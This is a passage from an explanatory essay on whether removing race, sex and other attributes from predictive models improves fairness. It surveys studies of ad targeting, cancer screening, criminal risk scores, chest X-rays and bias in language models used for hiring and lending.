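In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both tools the same deliberately skewed lists of people from public voter records. They then ran a neutral advertisement for Google's search engine. When the list contained only women, the ordinary tool delivered the advertisement to an audience that was 96.1% women, and the version without gender delivered it to one that was 91.2% women. Lists of voters from a single age group also produced audiences strongly skewed towards that age under both tools.

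Measuring race was harder because Facebook does not report it. The researchers relied on Facebook's estimates of how many people an advertisement could reach, and on voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They made source lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters, and much larger lists of 900,000 voters of each race to use as yardsticks. In one example, an audience could reach 397,000 people, but only 360,000 if the advertiser excluded the large white list. The audience therefore included about 37,000 of the 81,000 people whom Facebook could reach from that list, or 46%. The first full comparison gave these results:

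| Source list | Tool | Share of large Black list in the audience | Share of large white list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Removing the features did not narrow the racial gap in this test. The gap for the Black source list was 45 points with the ordinary tool and 50 with the new one. For the white source list, it was about 25 points with both. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 different source lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with the new tool. Most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race is unknown, and the researchers describe the racial result as suggestive. The gender result is firmer because Facebook reported the gender of the people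 reached.

The researchers also imagined an employer that wants to recruit people like its current staff. When they gave Special Ad Audiences a list of Facebook employees, it delivered a job advertisement to an audience that was 88% men, compared with 54% for a list of random Americans. Selecting people similar to the current staff was enough to reproduce the make-up of the workforce.

Delivery could be skewed even when the audience was balanced, because a separate algorithm decides which members of the audience see each advertisement. Within the same roughly balanced audience, the people who saw an advertisement for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those who saw one for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. Changing the features used to select the audience had no effect on the delivery algorithm.

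Those results describe a tool that Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to stop using for housing advertisements under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Meta also built the Variance Reduction System, which tries to make the people who see a housing advertisement resemble the people eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes experiments with real advertisements in which the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement lets Meta close a gap by showing fewer housing advertisements to everyone and apply the system only to small advertisers. The researchers' alternative avoided this trade-off, reaching more people in every group at a lower cost.

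### Cancer risk and kidney function

Doctors use risk models to decide who needs closer monitoring, and many hospitals have removed race from them. A high score in medicine usually leads to extra care, whereas in lending it leads to a refusal or a higher price.

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues studied 4,230 patients of a Southern California health system who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. They fitted a race-blind model and one that included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. Two further models that used race more extensively were less accurate overall, probably because some groups were small. The table compares the first two models when doctors follow up closely on anyone whose predicted risk of recurrence within three years is at least 5%. A missed recurrence is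 a patient whose cancer returned despite a predicted risk below 5%. A false alarm is a patient the model flagged whose cancer did not return.

| Patients | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
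| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The race-blind model missed more cancer recurrences among patients of colour than among white patients. Adding race shifted the model's warnings towards patients of colour, whose cancers returned more often, but the overall share of recurrences missed barely changed (7.2% without race, 7.3% with it). Adding race also widened the gap in false-alarm rates between the best and worst groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Leaving race out therefore narrowed the gap in false alarms but widened the gap in missed recurrences.

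Khor and colleagues concluded that including race made the model fairer on several measures, including calibration. The race-blind model overestimated recurrence for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones, and adding race largely corrected this. But the evidence of a benefit to Black patients is mixed. The model with race was slightly worse at ranking them by risk. On a measure that weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary follow-up, the race-blind model did better for Black and white patients and worse for the other two groups. Only about 76 of the 554 Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the difference between missing 8.3% and 7.0% of recurrences is about one patient.

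Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance*, had enough data to give a clearer answer, with records of 3.3 million mammograms from 931,186 women. They removed race from a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen a woman and whether to offer extra imaging. The remaining features were age, family history, previous biopsies, body mass index and breast density. Among women screened annually, the race-blind model predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women, and 28% more than occurred in Asian women.

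Removing race had a large effect on screening. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share the model had placed at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%, while among Asian women it rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. Both versions flagged roughly a fifth of all women, so removing race mostly changed which women were flagged.

The comparison has limits. When a model of this type has a separate term for each race, its predicted total matches the actual total for each race in the data used to fit it. Kerlikowske and colleagues used the records from which they had developed the original model, so the perfect calibration they report for the version with race largely follows from how it was fitted. The errors in the version without race are more informative. The study also did not measure whether extra screening prevented deaths. The model flagged 58.5% of all Black women screened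 annually when it included race and 24.1% when it did not. Most of the women flagged by the version with race would never develop advanced cancer, and extra screening exposes them to false positives and unnecessary biopsies.

Race can matter in a medical model because other features are recorded less accurately for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, examined family history of colorectal cancer, which is less informative for Black patients. Suppose people with a family history have a 4% risk and everyone else has a 2% risk. If a fifth of the Black patients whose records show no family history do have one, the average risk for Black patients with that entry is 2.4%. A race-blind model gives them the same score as white patients with the same entry, most of whom are at 2%. A model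 that includes race can learn the difference. Zink and co-authors let the weight on family history vary by race. Kerlikowske and colleagues report that this adjustment increased the share of Black participants in the group predicted to be at high risk.

Better measurement can sometimes make race unnecessary in a model. For years, doctors used the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filtered blood, and they adjusted the result for Black patients. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which dropping race led the equation to underestimate filtration by different amounts for Black and white people. They also note that some researchers have replaced race with other factors without losing accuracy for any group. One newer kidney equation uses a second blood marker, cystatin C.

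Other developers use information about the patient's neighbourhood. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, estimate the risk of heart disease without race and accept a deprivation index for the patient's zip code as an optional input. The index describes conditions that may affect health, but everyone in the area receives the same value, so a wealthy patient in a poor area looks more deprived than he is. This coarsening matters less when the other inputs include the patient's own blood pressure and cholesterol.

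The case for any substitute is weaker where race predicts little. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race and neighbourhood socioeconomic status* (2024) describes models of a condition that includes early colorectal cancer. In a model for the whole population, being African American multiplied the odds by 1.08, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.54. The feature-selection procedure had not chosen race, and the researchers added it by hand. But models fitted separately to African Americans and European Americans shared only two predictors, age and years of smoking. A single weight for race can be close to zero even when other features work differently in the two groups, though with margins this wide, the separate models could also have ended up with different predictors by chance.

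### A sex-neutral score in Broward County

One of the clearest examples of harm from deleting a variable concerns sex. The COMPAS scores in Broward County ran from 1 to 10 and did not depend on a defendant's sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among defendants who scored 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the range of scores.

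A judge who detains everyone scoring 6 or more will detain women who score 7 and release men who score 5, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. If she took sex into account, she could detain fewer people, particularly women, without increasing crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges already discount women's scores informally. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. Its Supreme Court accepted this in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but did not decide whether it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

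The same reasoning applies to any attribute that still predicts the label after the model accounts for the other features. In the earlier equation, let r be 1 for women and 0 for men. The weight c is then negative, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Deleting r makes women's scores too high and men's too low, unless other features compensate. If r were instead 1 for Black defendants and c were positive, deleting r would make their scores too low.

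The argument for putting the attribute back is weaker for race than for sex, because the label is less reliable for race. A model that receives race would raise Black defendants' scores by any part of c that reflects bias in arrests. The gap between men and women in Broward County is large enough that errors in recording rearrests are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why the effects differ in size

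Removing race hardly changed overall accuracy in any of these studies. The table uses the same ranking measure of accuracy as the earlier Broward County comparisons. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Study | Accuracy with race | Accuracy without race | A result that changed when the model lost race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coots and colleagues (also removed gender) | 66.7% | 66.5% | Approvals of Black applicants were 3 points higher |
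| Khor and colleagues | 75% | 75% | Missed recurrences among Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients rose from 1.6% to 10.0% |
| Kerlikowske and colleagues | 68.2% | 67.7% | The share of Black women's advanced cancers flagged fell from 75.3% to 47.5% |

A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude in each case that race made almost no difference. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how well a model ranks people within each group, and a model can rank them well while scoring a whole group too low.

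The effect of removing a feature depends partly on how many others the model has. Facebook's tool could draw on a great deal of data about online behaviour, so removing gender and zip code changed its results little. The breast cancer model had only five other features, none of which revealed much about race, so removing race sharply changed its scores for Black women. The personal-loan model falls between the two, because it had many features but they did not account for all of the difference in default.

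Removing race also changes little when race adds nothing to the prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a developer could then build an accurate model from the records of white men alone, given enough of them, because the same relationships would hold for everyone else. People who call for diverse training data are therefore often assuming that group membership matters to the prediction.

Whether removing race hurts a group also depends on what a high score leads to. The race-blind loan and breast cancer models both underestimated Black people's risk. In lending, this led to more approvals and lower interest rates, and probably narrowed the racial gap in approvals. In screening, it took extra care away from women who went on to develop advanced cancer. The benefit in lending is uncertain, because a borrower who defaults on an underpriced loan may be worse off than if the lender had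 refused it.

All of these comparisons assume that the labels are accurate. Khor and her co-authors identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment, so their data might miss recurrences in patients with poor access to care. If such patients were more often Black, a model that included race would underestimate Black patients' risk. A well-known health algorithm had a similar fault because it predicted spending instead of illness. Adding race to such a model or removing it would not correct the label.

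## Can race be removed from text and images?

Most of the models in the previous section used tables, from which a developer can delete a column labelled "race". A chest X-ray or a job application has no such column. An application can reveal the applicant's race through a name, college, club, address or dialect. This is also redundant encoding, but it is harder to inspect because nobody has listed the features in advance.

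A model that can infer race may still make decisions that do not depend on it. Researchers test whether a model can infer race by asking or training it to identify people's race. They test whether its decisions depend on race by changing a racial cue, such as a name, and checking whether the decision changes.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained image-recognition models to do it, using three collections of chest X-rays from about 244,000 patients and each patient's self-reported race. On the ranking measure of accuracy used earlier, where guessing scores 50%, the models scored 95% to 99% at identifying Black patients. On X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, they scored 96% to 98%.

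The researchers found no single property of the images that explained this and that a developer might therefore remove. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (55%), and the patients' diagnoses scored 61% at most. When the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the images to hide differences in bone density, the models still scored at least 94%. The researchers then divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one of them left accuracy at 90% or 91%, and a model that received only one square scored between 60% and 88%. Adding random noise cut accuracy to between 74% and 80%, and blurring cut it to between 64% and 72%. Models could still identify race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Degrading the images would probably make them useless for diagnosis before it removed race.

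These models were trained to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues also trained a network to detect disease, then replaced its last step with one that predicted race and left the rest unchanged. It scored 86% for Black patients, so the network contained information about race even though it had been trained to detect disease. The experiment does not show that the network used this information in its diagnoses, because the original last step may have given it no weight. The researchers worry that if a network did use it, radiologists could not tell from the images.

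### Résumés without names

Employers increasingly screen applications with large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The simplest test of whether such a model uses race is to change the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, and asked whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

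The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, invited only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suspect the results differ because developers changed how they adjust models after the initial training. These gaps are evidence that a name can affect a decision and that the direction of the effect can vary between models.

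Deleting names hides race only if nothing else reveals it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different ethnic groups and genders. Language models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.925 and 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1.

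Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with all the clues and 0.130 without any. The researchers always deleted languages last, so this does not establish that the other clues were uninformative. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) addressed this by giving every applicant in 620 Australian résumés the same language entry, "English", and varying only the description of community work and interests. Nine models were asked to choose among five backgrounds or answer that they could not tell. They chose the intended background 75.7% of the time overall and every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. A redaction program can easily delete a language field, but removing clues from ordinary sentences may mean deleting whole passages.

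Clues to race are also stronger for some groups than for others. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), four models identified race from résumés that included names. They recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. In the main experiment, five models, most of them older, estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. The average estimate was always higher for the male version than for the female one, by 1% to 3%, but differences by race varied from model to model.

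The evidence that models act on what they infer from nameless résumés is mixed. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models and found that résumés with Chinese or Caucasian associations generally ranked above those with Malay or Indian ones. The best and worst of the eight ethnicity-and-gender groups differed by about 6 or 7 percentage points, both in how often they won head-to-head comparisons and in how often they received the top score. Some clues, such as membership of a robotics club, may have counted as qualifications. In another test that changed only the languages, the Chinese version won most often in all four models, although no job required a particular language. An employer in Singapore might still value Mandarin, so this test cannot fully separate a useful skill from ethnicity.

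By contrast, Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on decisions. The minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point suitability score, though most models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a disparity to appear. When the researchers forced a model to choose between two résumés, minority applicants were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, far below the 80% guideline. But the models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. Once the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. Tan and colleagues had allowed ties and swapped the order of the résumés, so this artefact is unlikely to explain their result. The two studies also used different countries, clues and sets of models.

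Colleges present a similar problem in the United States. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard, Morehouse, Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions. Deleting colleges would also remove information about education, and a model might then rely more on the remaining information, as employers did when ban-the-box laws hid criminal records.

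### Dialect

A person's dialect can appear throughout their writing, so an employer cannot delete it as it would a name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. In one set, the texts in the two dialects had the same meaning, with "I be so happy" in one written as "I am so happy" in the other.

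The models associated African American English with traits more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive traits. In simulated decisions, the models were more likely to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook or guard than with jobs such as professor or economist, and they chose the death penalty for them more often in invented murder trials. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot explain it. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), found stronger hidden prejudice in larger models and in those trained with human feedback.

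In these experiments, the judgements changed when only the dialect did, which shows more than that race can be inferred from text. However, the experiments used short texts and artificial decisions, so they do not measure how often a real employer's system would treat applicants differently.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found the same kind of prejudice in three newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when a model rated both tweets together, and in some cases grew further when the researchers named the dialects. Training models to give both versions of a tweet the same score reduced the gap on some traits when they rated the tweets separately, but did not consistently reduce it when they rated them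 side by side. A lender or employer that tests applications one at a time could therefore miss a disparity that appears when its system ranks them.

### Mortgage applications

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 to compare the effect of stated race with that of weaker clues to race. They made six versions of each application, describing the applicant as Black or white and setting the credit score at 640, 715 or 790. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was described as Black, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Seven other models available in April 2024 also suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

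The researchers then deleted the line stating race and added a distinctively Black or white name. The approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest-rate gap to 0.10 points, or about $20 a month on a 30-year loan of $334,000. When they used cities instead of names and compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black population shares in each state, the interest-rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not significant. Names and cities may also suggest wealth, so race alone may not explain these gaps.

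Leaving out race, name and city together worked better. Bowen and colleagues gave the model financial details and the state for another 1,000 loans, and its suggested interest rates showed no racial gap among borrowers with similar credit risk. Redaction was probably easier because a short list of financial figures is more like a table than like a letter or a résumé.

Some newer models do not respond to names in this way. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names, a difference of two applications.

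### Telling a model to ignore race

A user can add an instruction to the prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. This takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals. It can work well, but Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that it could also make things worse. They asked two small models to judge invented applicants for university places and jobs, varying only the name to suggest that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white.

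Their bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across the four versions of an applicant, averaged over all applicants and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the name never changes a decision. If the model accepts an applicant under two names and rejects them under the other two, that applicant scores 50. A score of 13.5 means the name changed the decision for roughly 27% to 31% of applicants.

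| Study, model and task | Added instruction | Effect on disparity | Effect on acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, mortgages | Use no bias | Approval gap fell from 8.5 points to about zero; interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 points to 0.14 | No significant change for white applicants |
| Bowen and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, mortgages | Comply with fair-lending law | Approval gap fell by about 70%, interest-rate gap by about 30% | Not comparable with the rows below |
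| Nguyen and Tan: Gemma 2B, university places | Do not discriminate | Bias score rose from 13.5 to 19.6 | Fell by 25 points |
| Nguyen and Tan: Gemma 2B, university places | Ignore affirmative action | Bias score fell from 13.5 to zero | Model rejected everyone |
| Nguyen and Tan: LLaMA 3.2 3B, jobs | Do not discriminate | Bias score fell from 26.8 to 1.8 | Rose by 30 points, to nearly everyone |

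In the last two rows, the gap closed because the model gave everyone, or nearly everyone, the same answer.

Karvonen and Marks found that larger models could also be unstable. They tested four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed framework. In a simple test with names on résumés, the racial gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11, and Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black applicants, even after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity.

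Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the explanations did not help find the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cue changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model.

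### Editing the model's internal representation

Instructions leave information about race in place and ask the model not to use it. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information as the model processed each application. At each of its layers, or stages of calculation, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about white people and over texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that represented race. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

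v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of numbers that represents a piece of text, u is the direction, with a length of 1, and v·u is the text's position along it. The midpoint between the two groups' average positions is b. Suppose texts about white applicants average 7 and texts about Black applicants average 3, so b is 5. A text at 6.4 moves to 5, and the parts of v at right angles to u stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer.

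The method kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all four edited models, and usually below 1 point. The researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés with the added company details. It also reduced the preference for applicants from Howard and Morehouse, although the researchers had not used colleges to define the directions. This suggests that race, and not just the colleges' prestige, explained much of the preference.

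Editing lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models, perhaps because the direction also carried information the model needed for other tasks. A company that uses a commercial model through its provider's website usually cannot edit it. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and white applicants, and their tests generally left out detailed job descriptions.

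Nguyen and Tan had less success with their two small models. They searched for a group of directions, which they call a race subspace, and gave all applicants the same average values within it. This reduced Gemma's bias score by 37% to 57%, and LLaMA's by 32% on university places. The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions, so race was not confined to one direction that could easily be deleted. The subspace from the university task also reduced bias in Gemma's hiring decisions, but rewording the prompt or stating race outright could make the method fail. Karvonen and Marks's edit was more stable, though they used a different method on different models.

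Editing a model's internal representations can also reveal information that does not normally affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the difference between Gemma 3's representations of applications with Black and white names grew through nearly all the layers, although approval rates were almost equal. They took 32 approved applications with white names and added this difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the model's representations of them. At some middle layers, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Pushing refused applications with Black names towards white ones had little effect. A second model, Qwen2.5, responded most when the researchers pushed approved applications with Black names towards white ones.

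Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, perhaps partly because they were smaller to begin with. The normal racial difference was only about 1% of the size of the representation, so multiplying it by 40 was a large intervention. The experiment shows that Gemma 3 retained information about race that could change its decisions, but the nearly equal approval rates show that it did not noticeably use that information on these applications.

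## When does leaving a feature out help?

Removing debt from the model hurt safe borrowers in the two-district example because debt predicted default and the lender's records of default were accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems also assume that the outcome is measured correctly. When the label is biased, a feature can improve a model's predictions of the label by predicting its errors. Leaving that feature out can make the scores better predictors of the actual outcome.

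### Equal records, unequal policing

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) argue in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that label bias is a problem when developers give a model every available feature, as many do, and expect it to ignore the useless ones. Their main example is a judge who wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime but relies on a model that predicts arrests.

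*Redlining by Omission* gives the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives where policing is heavier. If neighbourhood has little effect on how often people offend, the person in the more heavily policed area has probably offended less, because fewer offences there produce the same record.

Suppose people in both areas commit four offences a year on average, and the police make an arrest for half of the offences in one area and a quarter in the other. One person in each area was arrested twice last year. Offending tends to move back towards the average, so suppose each person's number of offences next year will be halfway between last year's number and four.

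| | Person in the heavily policed area | Person in the lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Probable offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

If the model includes neighbourhood, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. A judge who read its score as a measure of danger would detain the less dangerous of the two. Without neighbourhood, the model gives both people the same score, which is also wrong as a measure of danger but does not rank the less dangerous person higher.

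Leaving out a feature that has the same weight for everyone reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome if the *sign condition* holds. The condition is that, among people who are alike on all the model's other features, the feature is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as one can see from the formula behind it. Let c be the feature's weight in a model of the label, and t the weight it would have in a model of the true outcome with the same other features. Keeping the feature changes the mean squared error by

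Vc(c − 2t)

where V is the part of the feature's variance that the other features do not explain. If c is positive, keeping the feature increases the error whenever t is less than half of c. Deleting a feature gives it a weight of zero, so deletion helps when zero is closer to the right weight than c is.

The lender that failed to record some white borrowers' defaults is an example. Its race-blind model scored South at 18% and North at 12%, although the true rate of serious payment trouble was 20% in both, so c is 6 points and t is zero. Deleting district gives everyone a score of 15%, which is still too low, but the mean squared error falls from 34 to 25 squared points and the penalty for living in South disappears.

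Label errors do not always justify leaving a feature out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, unrelated to any feature, a model with more features predicts the true outcome at least as well. Errors that vary with the features are the danger, especially when those features also reveal group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments in which label bias made models more unfair in datasets with strong proxies, and removing the correlated features could reduce the harm. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the most severe label bias made no significant difference.

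### Felony arrests with simulated offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They fitted one model to predict rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the latest arrest was in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

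Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where

s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between Z and offending among people with the same age and record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if his latest arrest was outside a high-policing area. If that arrest was inside one, the chance is 31% when ρ is −0.5 and 55% when ρ is 0.5.

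The model without area ranked people better by simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the model with area did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Whether to include area therefore depends on ρ, which cannot be determined from the arrest records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite evidence that policing affects who gets caught. In Seattle, for instance, the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. This evidence supports the claim that arrests are a biased label, but it does not establish the value of ρ.

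### Spending in place of illness

Medical records allow a more direct test, because they can include both the label and something close to the true outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programs offering extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and a score in the top 45% prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrollment. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

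The algorithm's manufacturer had excluded race from the inputs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year, and its predictions were roughly calibrated by race. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients.

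The two findings are compatible because health systems spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest the gap reflects other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped was equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

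They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
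| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share without adding or removing any feature. Doctors had corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

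Some developers cannot change the label, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined whether deleting features would help them. They used a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy, and kept future cost as the label. One model had 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other had only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the program, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

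This is the best evidence that removing features can improve both accuracy and equity. But the researchers removed 22 features at once, so the gain could come from dropping past costs, race, age or sex. Unlike the commercial algorithm, their larger model included race, which would have lowered Black patients' scores if being Black predicted lower spending.

Such features can be hard to recognise. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These reflect heavy use of health care, and people who see doctors often are presumably also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed. Ordinary checks may also miss the fault in the label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity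 test as a good measure of need.

### Reasons that do not depend on the label

Some people would exclude a feature even if the label were perfect, because the feature reflects past discrimination. Suppose Black borrowers have less in savings because lenders refused their grandparents mortgages. Savings still predict default, and deleting them would make scores less precise for Black applicants who have savings. The argument for deletion is that lenders, not the descendants of people they wronged, should bear the cost. This argument is stronger for bail, where a lower risk score spares someone from jail, than for credit, where it may lead to a loan the borrower cannot repay.

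Others *object to being judged by certain facts*. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) lists inputs that a bail algorithm might use, including a defendant's psychological evaluations, drug use as a child and family criminal background. Someone detained partly because of his brother's convictions can reasonably complain that he did not commit those crimes. Such a complaint is more persuasive when the feature describes someone else's conduct than when the person merely did not choose it, since nobody chooses their age and many people accept its use.

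Leaving a feature out can also help when the feature is easy to manipulate. Suppose a lender discovers that applicants with $1,000 in a savings account default less often. Once applicants know this, some will borrow $1,000 for a week, and the weight the model learned from old records will be too large. By the formula above, the lender should drop the feature if its predictive value has fallen by more than half. Manipulation can also create a new disparity, because applicants with richer relatives can borrow the money more easily.

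Finally, *using race may be wrong in itself*, or unlawful. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe two views in debates about US constitutional law: that it is wrong to sort people by race, and that it is wrong to keep a disadvantaged group down. On the first view, a model should exclude race even if this makes it less accurate for everyone. On the second, whether to exclude race depends on who gains. The breast cancer model is a hard case for the first view, because without race it flagged far fewer of Black women's advanced cancers.

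### Race in kidney and lung equations

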